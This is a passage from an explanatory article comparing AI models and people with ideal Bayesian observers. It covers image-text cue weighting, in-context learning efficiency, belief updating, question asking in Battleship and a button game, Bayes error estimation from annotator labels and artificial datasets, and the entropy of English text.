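The models were therefore not just following whichever source gave the clearer answer. The influence of one source also depended little on the other, since the interaction added almost nothing. When Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the image and made the passage vaguer instead of scrambling it, the same weights predicted preferences about as well as new ones did.

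The weights help explain why earlier researchers found that such models rely too much on text. In the undamaged pairs, evidence from the text was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as evidence from the image, probably because the answer is explicit in the passage, while the model has to work out what the image shows. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave text only 56–68% of the weight they gave images, but strong enough text could still overcome their bias toward images.

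These results concern only consistency. The pairs have no correct answer, because nothing in the experiment determines whether the sky was grey or blue, so neither an error rate nor efficiency can be calculated. Halving the weight of text, for example, would make good use of the evidence if passages were often wrong, but not if they were nearly always right. To measure efficiency, an experimenter would have to set how often each source is right at each level of damage, then score the models' answers against the correct ones.

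The preferences are also an indirect measure of the answer a model would give. When Barua and colleagues let the models reason before choosing between the two answers, the choice matched the measured preference in 75–82% of the cases where the order of the options did not affect the choice.

### Larger and newer models

The models in all three studies are older or much smaller than the best ones available in late 2026, and comparing models by size doesn't clearly show how those would behave. In Xie and Alanwar's test, the largest model came closest to the ideal weights, but an older model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) beat a newer one with 8 billion. Barua and colleagues repeated their experiment on larger versions of three of their models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The two-weight rule fitted these slightly better (R² of 0.76 to 0.87), and the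 larger Qwen3.5 favoured images about as strongly as the smaller one.

Some newer models still have trouble with images. In *ChemArgus* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol scored between 23% and 30% in runs with images and between 30% and 37% in text-only runs. Claude Opus 5 scored between 54% and 65% with images and about 62% with text only. We can't tell from these scores whether a model misreads the images or gives the wrong weights to images and text. Separating the two would require testing each source alone, at several levels of reliability, and comparing the model's combined answers with an ideal observer's.

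## How close to optimal are AI models at learning from examples and asking questions?

AI models come close to the best possible learner when they have only a few examples, or when they can work through the calculation before answering. They fall further behind when they must answer immediately from a lot of evidence. The main tests use tasks in which the researchers chose the process that generates the data, so they could calculate an ideal observer's score.

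### The Bayes-optimal learner

In-context learning is a model's learning of a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A prompt might list pairs of numbers, each an input and a noisy output, and end with a new input whose output the model has to predict. Several rules could explain the pairs. The ideal observer for this task, called the Bayes-optimal learner, does not pick one of them. It gives each rule h a posterior probability, works out what each rule predicts, and averages the predictions:

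prediction = Σₕ p(h | examples) · (prediction of h)

Suppose a straight line has a posterior of 60% and predicts 2, while a curve has a posterior of 40% and predicts 3. With a squared-error penalty, the best answer is the weighted average, 2.4. Answering 2, the more likely rule's prediction, adds 0.16 to the expected penalty. With more examples, one rule usually ends up with nearly all the probability, so averaging makes little difference.

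Nobody programs a language model to learn optimally from examples, but training may push it in that direction. A network that learns to predict across a mixture of tasks has the lowest average error if it adapts to each new task as fast as the evidence allows. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* defines Bayes-optimality this way in its account of in-context learning.

### Counting the examples

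Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, measured how close a trained network gets to optimal performance. In their task, each prompt contains noisy points from a hidden curve made of sine and cosine waves. A program picks the number of frequencies in the curve, from one to ten, and draws the size of each wave at random. The Bayes-optimal learner fits a curve for each possible number of frequencies and averages the ten fits, weighting each by its posterior probability.

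The network was a small transformer, the type behind most language models. Joo and Klabjan trained a separate copy for each of nine combinations of signal strength and noise, using prompts of 50 examples, and tested it with up to 100. Each copy was trained and tested on the same kind of curves, so it had ample opportunity to learn the prior.

They then counted how many examples the transformer and the optimal learner each needed to reach the same average error. The transformer's efficiency is the optimal learner's count divided by the transformer's count. They ranked the targets by difficulty, using the range of errors the transformer achieved.

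| Target | Examples needed, relative to the optimum | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (30th percentile or below) | at most about 1.1 times | at least 0.91 |
| Harder (70th percentile) | about 1.2 times | 0.83 |
| Hardest (99th percentile) | about 1.45 times | 0.69 |

A target at the 30th percentile took 19 examples on average, so the transformer was nearly optimal with the short prompts that people often use. The last row may still overstate how well the transformer did, because the ranking leaves out any target that it never reached.

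Joo and Klabjan also compared the transformer with three standard statistical methods that choose a single number of frequencies instead of averaging. The transformer beat all three when examples were few. It failed on demanding targets in about a fifth of cases, even with three times as many examples as the best method needed.

### Is the loss inherent?

Joo and Klabjan argue that the growing inefficiency is inherent in in-context learning. Apart from noise in the outputs, the transformer's error has two parts. The first is the error that even the optimal learner makes because it has seen too few examples, which shrinks towards zero as examples are added. The second is the transformer's additional error beyond the optimal learner's, which stopped shrinking after a few examples in their experiments.

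If the excess never falls below some floor, the transformer has to make up for it with more examples. Each further example teaches less than the one before, so the number of extra examples grows as the target gets harder. Suppose the optimal learner's error after t examples is 1/t, and the transformer's is 1/t + 0.01:

| Target error | Examples for the optimal learner | Examples for the transformer |
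|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | never reaches it |

The argument depends on the floor, which Joo and Klabjan infer from their measurements and then assume in their proof. They tested it by training on prompts of up to 200 examples and by scaling the transformer from half to three times its original depth and width. The floor dropped each time but did not disappear.

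That is weak evidence for an inherent limit. Any network that imperfectly copies the optimal learner will have some floor, and a floor that keeps dropping with size could be negligible in a model thousands of times larger. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* cites work by Akyürek and colleagues in which the learning methods inside transformers approached Bayesian ones as the networks grew. Joo and Klabjan argue that lowering the floor through size alone would be extremely expensive. But their transformer also had to answer in a single pass, whereas a model that can write and run code could fit all ten curves and average them, as the optimal learner does.

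### From small transformers to language models

A language model is trained on text rather than millions of practice curves, so there is less reason to expect it to have the right prior. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) acknowledges that small transformers can closely match exact posteriors in controlled tasks, and that theory predicts this under certain assumptions, but notes that no theorem extends the result to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

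Full-size language models also fail some simple tests of optimality. When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayes-optimal learner gives the same answer whatever the order, but language models often change theirs, according to *Everything Is Prediction*. Extra evidence also can't hurt an ideal observer, which is free to ignore it. Yet in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that on several long-text tasks, most of the Qwen3 language models they tested were most accurate at a certain prompt length and got worse when shown more of the text. They argue, much as Joo and Klabjan would, that a longer prompt lowers the optimal error but makes the optimum harder to approximate.

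In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) compared language models with an exact posterior. In one of their tasks, a hidden program turns one string of 0s and 1s into another, and the model has to predict the output for a new string from a few examples. The programs use a language with only five instructions, so Ozelim and Zenil could list all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. They gave shorter programs more prior weight, then discarded every program that contradicted an example. The posterior probability of an output is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs producing it.

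The models got up to 92% of the answers right, but their probabilities were far from the posterior. Of the 46 set-ups that revealed probabilities, 45 were further from the posterior than a rule that always gives equal chances to "0", "1" and "end". Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the posterior. As they saw more examples, the models also lost about one correct answer for every two they gained, while the exact calculation lost one for every nine.

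Nobody told the models about the five-instruction language or the prior, though. A model whose own prior favors rules a person would invent could update perfectly and still reach a different posterior from the reference. Ozelim and Zenil therefore warn against reading the gap as irrationality, and say the test still needs a version that tells the models how the programs are generated. They also selected the test problems for length and learnability instead of drawing them from the prior, so their reference is not a strict ceiling even on this test.

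### Updating beliefs over several rounds

An assistant that helps the same person repeatedly has to learn their preferences from their choices. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated flight booking. Each simulated user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. There are only 624 possible users, so a program called the Bayesian Assistant can keep an exact posterior over all of them.

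Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy on new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
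| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Llama 3 70B, the best of the models not trained for the task, needed five rounds to reach the accuracy that the Bayesian Assistant had after one. If each round counts as a sample, its efficiency at that accuracy was about 0.2. Several models barely improved after the first round, and neither 30 rounds nor a prompt to reason step by step helped much.

Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses worked better than training on the correct choices, even though many of the guesses were wrong. This is likely because the best guess always follows from the evidence, while the evidence after one round doesn't determine the correct choice, so a model that copies the correct choice learns little about how to use evidence. The improvement also carried over to other tasks. Training on the guesses raised Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels, and from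 54% to 73% at recommending products in a simulated web shop.

When Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with 500 real people, the language models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself, so its performance was no longer an upper limit. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that all preferences are equally common and that users always follow them, but real people tended to want cheap flights and sometimes chose against their stated preferences.

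Newer models that reason at length before answering do much better at this kind of updating. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces ProteinWorld, a test in which a model identifies invented proteins from a series of experiments. Every test has new names and random probabilities, so a model can't rely on memory. After each result, the model states a probability for every type of protein, and the researchers compare these with the exact posterior.

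Without reasoning, the models broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When the probabilities had no exact formula, models that could run code still approximated the posterior closely. So failing to update correctly is not a general limit of language models. But a model can calculate an exact posterior only if it knows how the evidence arises, and outside a test like this it would have to work that out.

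### What makes a question informative

A scientist or a doctor also has to decide which evidence to collect. The usual measure of a good question is its expected information gain (EIG), the average amount by which the answer will reduce uncertainty:

EIG = H(before) − average H(after)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes/no questions that each halve the possibilities are enough to find the right one.

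Suppose a ship is equally likely to be in any of eight squares. Asking "Is it in the left half?" leaves four squares whatever the answer, so the entropy falls from 3 bits to 2. The EIG is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no question. Asking "Is it in the top left corner?" locates the ship if the answer is yes, but that happens one time in eight. Otherwise seven squares remain, with an entropy of 2.81 bits. The average entropy afterwards is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the EIG is only 0.54 bits.

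Unreliable answers lower the ceiling. If p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and ε is the probability that the reply is wrong, then

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(x) is now the entropy of a yes/no event with probability x. If 10% of replies are wrong, the first question is worth 0.53 bits and the second 0.25.

### People and models at Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare people and language models in a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. A "captain" tries to sink hidden ships on an 8 by 8 grid with at most 40 shots. The captain can also ask a partner, who sees the whole board, up to 15 yes/no questions. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. Three language models played as captain on the same boards, with GPT-5 as their partner.

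The researchers calculated a question's EIG by translating it into a short computer program and running it on many boards that fitted what the captain knew. They assumed 10% of answers were wrong, which limits EIG to 0.531 bits per question. They also built captains that combined a language model with Bayesian calculations. The language model proposed up to ten questions. A program picked the one with the highest EIG, chose the square most likely to contain a ship, and decided whether to ask or shoot.

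The targeting score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and rewards captains for hitting all the ships with few wasted shots.

| Captain | Bits per question | Questions with no information | Questions per game | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 3% | 8.2 | 0.615 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 19% | 14.9 | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 15% | 14.1 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.716 |
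| Llama-4-Scout with Bayesian calculations | 0.490 | 0% | 15.0 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o with Bayesian calculations | 0.513 | 0% | 15.0 | 0.782 |

People's questions had 66% of the maximum possible value, and GPT-5's had 89%. The two older models did worse than people and often asked questions whose answers they could already have worked out.

Better questions alone did little for the older models. When a program picked only Llama-4-Scout's questions, their value nearly doubled to 0.469 bits, but the targeting score rose only from 0.367 to 0.393. When a program picked only its shots, the score rose to 0.685. The model had been gathering useful information and then failing to use it when choosing where to fire. People also lost a lot in choosing their shots. A program that asked no questions and always fired at the square most likely to be a hit scored 0.614, the same as people who asked eight questions.

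With all the calculations, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people on matched boards rose from 8% to 82%. It also beat GPT-5 in 67% of games, at about 1% of the cost. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly when a program picked its questions or shots.

Even the Bayesian captains could in principle be beaten. They choose the best of the questions a language model proposes, and they look only one step ahead because planning a whole game is too hard to calculate. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024), an earlier Battleship study by the same group, treated the question that rules out half the boards as ideal. That is right for a single question, but a less informative question could lead to a better shot or question later.

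### Choosing evidence and using it

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game simple enough to have an exact optimum. One of four buttons is biased and lights up red 90% of the time, while the other three light up red half the time. Otherwise, the buttons light up green. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, some of which have blocked buttons, and then says which button is biased. If the first press gives a red light, the probability that the pressed button is biased rises from 25% to 37.5%.

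The best strategy is to keep pressing whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one, then name the most likely button at the end. It succeeds in 67.8% of games on average. People and the best language models both succeeded in about 61%.

To find out where players fell short, the researchers had a program make the final choice from the evidence each player had collected. The difference between 67.8% and the program's score is the loss from choosing evidence badly, and the difference between the program's score and the player's own is the loss from using that evidence badly.

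| Player | Lost by choosing evidence | Lost by using it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

Extended reasoning cut the loss from using evidence imperfectly by 10.9 points on average, but the loss from choosing evidence by only 3.0. Every model chose evidence worse than people did, even gpt-oss-20b, which spent more of its reasoning on deciding what to press than on the final answer.

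This seems to conflict with the Battleship results, where GPT-5 asked more informative questions than people. The reason may be that the two games call for different strategies. A good Battleship question splits the possibilities evenly, whereas the best move in the button game is usually to return to the button that already looks most suspicious. A model that tries to explore all four buttons would do badly in the button game, even if it thinks of good questions.

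## What can be measured when the optimum cannot be calculated?

The button game has an exact optimum because its designers chose every probability in it. Nobody chose the probabilities behind photographs, speech or ordinary text, so nobody can calculate an ideal observer's score on them. Researchers use substitutes, some of which give a lower bound on the best possible score by proving that a certain score is achievable. With a lower bound, they can prove that a machine could beat people by some amount. To show that a superhuman AI has no room left to improve, they would need an upper bound, which is a proof that no performer could average more than a certain score. Upper bounds are much harder to get.

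### Averaging people's uncertainty

In *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate the Bayes error for two classes of images by averaging the smaller of each image's two posterior probabilities. Given those probabilities, the method requires neither the images nor a trained classifier. Suppose three photographs have probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50 of showing an animal. The best possible guesser would be wrong 5%, 30% and 50% of the time, so the estimated Bayes error is the average, 28%. With exact probabilities for 10,000 photographs, the estimate would be within 0.7 percentage points of the true Bayes error at least 95% of the time.

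Exact probabilities are rarely available, so researchers ask several people to label each item and use the share who chose each class. With two classes, the smaller share estimates the lowest possible error rate on that item. This estimate is too low on average when there are few annotators, because a majority that arises by chance makes the item look more certain than it is. For example, if the true probability that a photograph shows an animal is 0.50, the lowest possible error rate is 50%. A single annotator must say "animal" or "not animal", so the smaller share is always zero. It averages 25% with two annotators, 38% with ten, and still only 44% with fifty.

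The bias is much smaller for items that are nearly certain, because most labellers rarely choose the wrong class by chance. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) used this in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* to prove a tighter limit on the bias. Their example is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, each labelled by about 50 people for a companion dataset called CIFAR-10H. For sorting animals from objects, the earlier proof allowed a bias of up to 56 percentage points, and the new one allows at most 0.28. But a good classifier gets only 0.05% of these images wrong, so a bias within the new limit could still be several times the error being estimated.

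### When a model beats the estimate

A second problem with people's labels is that they measure only how uncertain people are, and adding annotators cannot fix this. Ishida and colleagues encountered this problem with CIFAR-10. They sorted its ten categories into two classes in four ways, and each time a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, had a lower error rate than the estimated Bayes error. If the estimate were right, this could happen only by luck.

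The model's error rate probably fell below the estimate because the two sets of labels were produced differently. The original labels go back to the search terms people used to collect full-size photographs, while the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and often disagreed. The researchers had first suspected overfitting, since some test images have near-copies in the training set. The model did make more errors on a new set of photographs, but its error rate stayed below the estimate.

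But the model was given the same shrunken images and rarely got them wrong, so the images must have contained evidence that the annotators couldn't fully use. An estimate based on the annotators' disagreement therefore sets the ceiling too low for a model that can use more of that evidence.

Ishida and colleagues also scored the model against labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers. If 80% of people call an image an animal, a model that answers "animal" is wrong on 20% of the draws, however clear the image is. Scored this way, the model's error was equal to the estimate or slightly higher. So the estimate is a sensible limit on how well a model can predict a random annotator's answer, but not on how well it can identify what is in the photograph.

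People can also be too confident. If every annotator mislabels an image in the same way, it adds nothing to the estimated error, even if the image is highly ambiguous. Estimates from raw human labels can therefore be too high or too low, so they don't provide a bound on the best possible accuracy.

### Correcting the labels

Ushio and colleagues propose a correction called isotonic calibration for cases where each item also has one label from the process that researchers want to predict. The method sorts the items by the share of annotators who said "animal", then finds the probabilities that best fit the single labels and never decrease as that share rises. If about 70% of annotators called each image in a group an animal, and 99% of those images really are animals, the corrected probability for the group is about 99%. With enough items, the resulting estimate approaches the true Bayes error,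 as long as the annotators' shares put the items in the right order.

Calibrated labels alone don't guarantee an accurate estimate of the Bayes error. If two equally common classes never overlap, the Bayes error is zero. Labels that give every item a probability of 50% are perfectly calibrated, because half the items belong to each class, but the estimated Bayes error is 50%. The labels also need to put the items in the right order of probability. In simulations, the estimates were almost exact when fewer than about 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order and the labels had no other noise.

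The ordering fails for a superhuman model. Two photographs may each split the annotators 60 to 40, even though a superhuman model can distinguish them because one is clearly a deer and the other is truly ambiguous. No correction based on the annotators' answers can separate the two. The corrected labels measure the error of the best decision-maker who sees only those answers. Someone who sees the images can do at least as well, so the corrected labels give a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy, apart from sampling error.

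The same reasoning applies to peer review. Ishida and colleagues converted reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, into probabilities of acceptance. Their estimates of the Bayes error ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022. They treat this error as the intrinsic difficulty of the decision, assuming that the committee in effect accepts each paper at random, with the probability its scores imply. But the calculation uses only the average score, so a predictor that also used the paper and the reviews might do better.

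### Estimating from ordinary labels

Most datasets have only one label per item, so the usual approach is to estimate each item's class probabilities from the labels of similar items. If seven of the ten images most similar to a given image show animals, the probability that it shows an animal is perhaps 70%. In *Learning to Benchmark*, Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019) count the members of each class within a fixed distance of each item, combine the counts for several distances, and prove that the result approaches the exact Bayes error as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the probabilities change smoothly from one item to the next.

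But close neighbours are rare when each item consists of many numbers. In *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) note that the data required by such methods grow roughly as (1/ε)ᵈ, where ε is the distance and d is how many numbers describe an item. With a distance of 0.1, items of only ten numbers would require about ten billion examples, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers.

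*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the estimates go wrong, using programs that generate short memos about imaginary cases. One program draws values for eight qualities of a research paper, such as novelty and clarity, adds a hidden random adjustment, and accepts the paper if the total is high enough. Another decides in a similar way whether a company defaults on its debts. Each memo about a paper reveals some or all of the eight qualities but never the adjustment. To get the exact probability of acceptance, the researchers add up the probabilities of all the hidden states that would produce the same memo and work out what share of that total leads to acceptance. For one memo about a sound but narrow theoretical paper, the probability is 86%.

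They then gave two standard neighbour-based methods up to 4,000 labelled cases. These methods report a range that should contain the Bayes error, but the whole range often lay above the true value, especially in the easiest version of each task. Adding cases improved the estimates only slowly. Removing irrelevant details, such as the number of pages, lowered the estimates in the easiest version but did not fix them. This is probably because the nearest neighbours still differed in ways that mattered, and the methods treated those differences as noise. So a model may be able to achieve an error below even the lower end of such a range. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) adds that results may vary from one distribution to another.

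With real data nobody knows the right answer, but researchers can still catch bad estimators by adding noise of their own. Ushio and colleagues used a test of this kind, called FeeBee. Suppose the Bayes error of a two-class dataset is 4%, and someone replaces the labels of a random 20% of items with coin flips. Half of the coin flips match the best guess, so the new Bayes error is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 4% = 13.2%

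After the noise is added, the Bayes error is at least 10%, whatever it was before. This is an upper bound on performance, although it comes entirely from the added noise. An estimator that gives 8% must be wrong, but one that gives 11% may also be wrong, so passing the test is weak evidence that an estimator is accurate.

### Artificial twins

Theisen and colleagues calculate the exact Bayes error of an artificial dataset that resembles a real one, rather than approximating the Bayes error of the real one. They train a normalizing flow, a network that turns random Gaussian numbers into images through a series of reversible steps. Each class of image starts from its own Gaussian distribution. Because reversible steps preserve all the evidence about an image's class, the images have the same Bayes error as the Gaussian distributions, and researchers can calculate that error. Widening each distribution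 makes the classes overlap more, which produces harder versions of the same dataset.

The Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, is known exactly for the artificial dataset. Theisen and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 artificial images resembling handwritten digits or items of clothing. The networks came close to the Bayes error on the easy versions and were further from it on the hard ones. On clothing images at the default difficulty, newer designs did better than older ones, but even the best had an error rate well above the Bayes error.

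Treating the twin's Bayes error as the ceiling for the real dataset is riskier:

| Dataset | Bayes error of the artificial twin | Best model's error on the real dataset (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.76% | 0.99% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 4.59% | 3.92% |
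| Handwritten characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 16.4% | 24.0% |

Real models beat the twin's Bayes error on six of the eleven datasets in the study. On CIFAR-10, the best real model made about an eighth as many errors as this supposed minimum. The flow apparently blurs together classes that are distinct in real photographs, and Theisen and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few photographs. The twin's Bayes error is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real one, and they say there is no obvious way to tell how far apart the two are. Still, ranking the datasets by the twin's Bayes error gave much the same order of difficulty as ranking them by the best models' errors.

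The clothing row also casts doubt on an estimate from people's labels. Ishida and colleagues collected several labels for each Fashion-MNIST test image and estimated a Bayes error of 3.48% for the simpler task of separating shirts, coats, dresses and similar items from everything else. A model that picks the right category out of ten also gets this two-way choice right, so the model with an error of 3.09% on all ten categories must have an error of 3.09% or less on the simpler task. The minimum therefore can't be 3.48%, at least with the dataset's original labels.

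The memos in *ProbabilityBench* serve roughly the same purpose for text as the artificial images do for photographs, though they follow fixed templates and don't imitate any particular real dataset. Dai and colleagues use them to measure how much worse a model's probabilities are than the ideal ones, with the same logarithmic penalty as before. As the number of labelled examples in the prompt increased from 0 to 50, GPT-5.6 Luna's excess penalty on the peer-review task rose from 0.20 to 0.41. For Jev, a model designed to output decisions with probabilities, it fell from 0.25 to 0.20. An ideal observer would score zero, but it knows the program's rules from the start, and no model could fully infer them from 50 examples.

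### Trained networks as a bound from below

The most common substitute for an ideal observer is the best trained network available. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* calls such networks "approximate ideal observers". They are not guaranteed to reach the optimum, because someone may later build a better one. People still outperform them on many visual tasks, which proves that the networks are below the optimum on those tasks.

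A network's score proves that performance at least that good is possible. If people misclassify 10% of a set of images and a network misclassifies 4%, the Bayes error is at most 4%, so superhuman headroom is at least 6 percentage points. The network has already achieved those 6 points, and how much further the error rate could fall is unknown.

This holds for any performer, so the best bound comes from whoever does best, whether that is a network, a person or a team of both. The bound also requires test items that the network has not seen. Ishida and colleagues cite a finding that about 3% of CIFAR-10's test images have a copy or near-copy in the training set. A network that has memorised those images has evidence that an ordinary observer lacks, so its score may exceed the ceiling for new images.

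Several networks may level off at the same score because they share a weakness rather than because they have reached the optimum. For example, nobody could have told how far ResNet-18 fell short on irregular textures if the optimum had not been known. More training data, different designs and larger models make a hidden gap less likely, but they do not rule it out.

### Evidence that people miss

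Networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not thought possible. Such a result is interesting because even one successful network shows that the image contains the answer, which people would naturally doubt when they can't do better than chance themselves.

A network's accuracy sets a lower limit on how much information the photographs contain. Suppose a network correctly identified the sex of 90% of new patients, half of them men and half women. The Bayes error could then be no higher than 10%. An ideal observer of the lamp would need a d′ of about 2.6 to do as well, so the photographs would be at least as informative as a lamp with that d′. Failure would be much weaker evidence that the photographs lack the information, because a better network might still succeed.

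When a network can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina and doctors cannot, two checks help interpret the result. The first is to test the network on photographs from other clinics, in case it relied on something that happens to go with the answer in one dataset, such as a clinic that photographs mostly women with one type of camera. The second is to train people on labelled examples and then test them on new ones, to find out whether human vision can use the evidence. Doctors have no reason to guess a patient's sex from the retina, so they may have failed only because nobody taught them the task.

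Famous feats are also a biased sample, because researchers notice when a network succeeds at something surprising but seldom publish what it failed to find. Each feat sets a lower bound on the best possible performance at one task, but a collection of them is weak evidence of how much people miss in general.

### People and models at predicting text

Text prediction allows a more systematic comparison because text supplies thousands of test questions. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read web pages one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The participants guessed each token, then saw the correct one before guessing the next.

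Human participants guessed the next token correctly 29% of the time over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and even a model with about a thousandth as many parameters beat every participant. The seven people who each made over 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't help much. Part of the gap may exist because people aren't used to working with tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when only whole-word tokens were counted.

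A good predictor must identify the most likely token and also estimate accurately how likely the alternatives are. People can't state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues showed another 54 people the real next token alongside one from a small language model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used many such comparisons to estimate the probability that people implicitly assign to the real token. This method tends to overestimate people's performance, but they still did worse than GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019.

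These results show that performance well above the human level is possible, because models have already reached it, but they don't show what the best possible performance is. Human predictions don't show this either. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia, 2024) compared the range of next words that people suggest with the probabilities from GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT, and found a poor match. But the spread of readers' guesses is not the true distribution of what writers write next, any more than annotators' disagreement is the true uncertainty of an image. A model could therefore differ from people because it predicts worse than they do or because it predicts better.

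### The entropy of text

For predictions in the form of probabilities, the ceiling is the entropy of the text, meaning the average uncertainty about what comes next that remains even for a predictor with the true probabilities. A predictor's score is its average surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. Suppose a sentence can continue in two equally likely ways. The ideal predictor gives each a probability of 50% and has an average surprisal of 1 bit. A predictor that gives them 80% and 20% averages

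½ · log₂(1/0.8) + ½ · log₂(1/0.2) = 1.32 bits

If a model's average surprisal is 1.32 bits and 0.32 bits of that is the penalty for having the wrong probabilities, the remaining 1 bit is the entropy, which no predictor can remove. In real text we can measure only the total, so we can't tell how much of it a better predictor could remove. Since the penalty is never negative, a model's average surprisal is never below the entropy. Like any trained network's score, it therefore gives a lower bound on the best possible performance.

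Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the first estimate of the entropy of English by having people guess the next character of a passage. He got about 1 bit per character, compared with 4.8 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories and measured an average surprisal of 3.7 bits per token. At three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

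The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the entropy depends on how much of the text the predictor has already seen. Shannon thought the entropy stopped falling after about 100 characters of context. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters. On web pages, the models' surprisal was still falling after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. As the context grew, the models predicted a growing share of the tokens with near certainty. Poetry was harder to predict, and its surprisal seemed to level off.

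The long-range fall reflects the text itself, not just the models. Scheibner and colleagues counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance, without using a model, and found small but real correlations across thousands of characters. "The entropy of English" therefore has no single value, because each extra page provides new evidence and raises the best possible performance.

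Three of the four models had almost the same surprisal once the context was longer than 1,000 characters. They may all be close to the true entropy, but they also share a basic design and learned from similar data, so they could all be missing the same patterns. A model that saw a passage in training can also predict it better than the entropy would allow for a new reader, and its surprisal is then no longer an upper bound on that entropy. Recent news avoids this problem, so Scheibner and colleagues included dated BBC articles in their collection.

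Zhong and colleagues tried to estimate the entropy without relying on a model's predictions. They had a language model split each story into at most four meaningful chunks, then split each chunk in the same way, often down to single tokens. The chunk sizes resembled those from a simple random process whose entropy is about 3.6 bits per token, close to the 3.7 they had measured. They chose the limit of four to fit the chunk sizes, not the entropy, so that choice didn't guarantee the match.

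The comparison with random trees covers only the sizes of the chunks, pooled over many stories. Real trees could have the same chunk sizes and still be far more predictable, since where a story divides depends on what it is about. For the comparison to supply the missing bound from above, real trees would have to be as random as the random ones, and each story would have to determine its own tree. The entropy of the stories could then not be lower than the entropy of the trees, which would mean that Llama-3.3-70B was already nearly perfect at predicting these stories.

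## How much of the gap to optimal is a matter of computing power?

An observer can fall short of a perfect score because the evidence doesn't settle the question, or because working out the answer takes too much computation. The standard ideal observer has unlimited computing power, so it makes mistakes only when evidence is missing. For example, when the lamp's meter shows 11, no amount of calculation will reveal the setting. In chess, by contrast, the board shows everything that matters, so an ideal observer would never make a mistake, and every mistake by a person or program is a failure of computation.

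Most tasks are limited by both computation and the available evidence, and an ordinary efficiency score combines the two limits. Separating them helps predict what could improve the score. Faster machines and better algorithms can close a computational gap, but only new evidence can raise the ceiling set by the evidence.

### Perfect play in solved games

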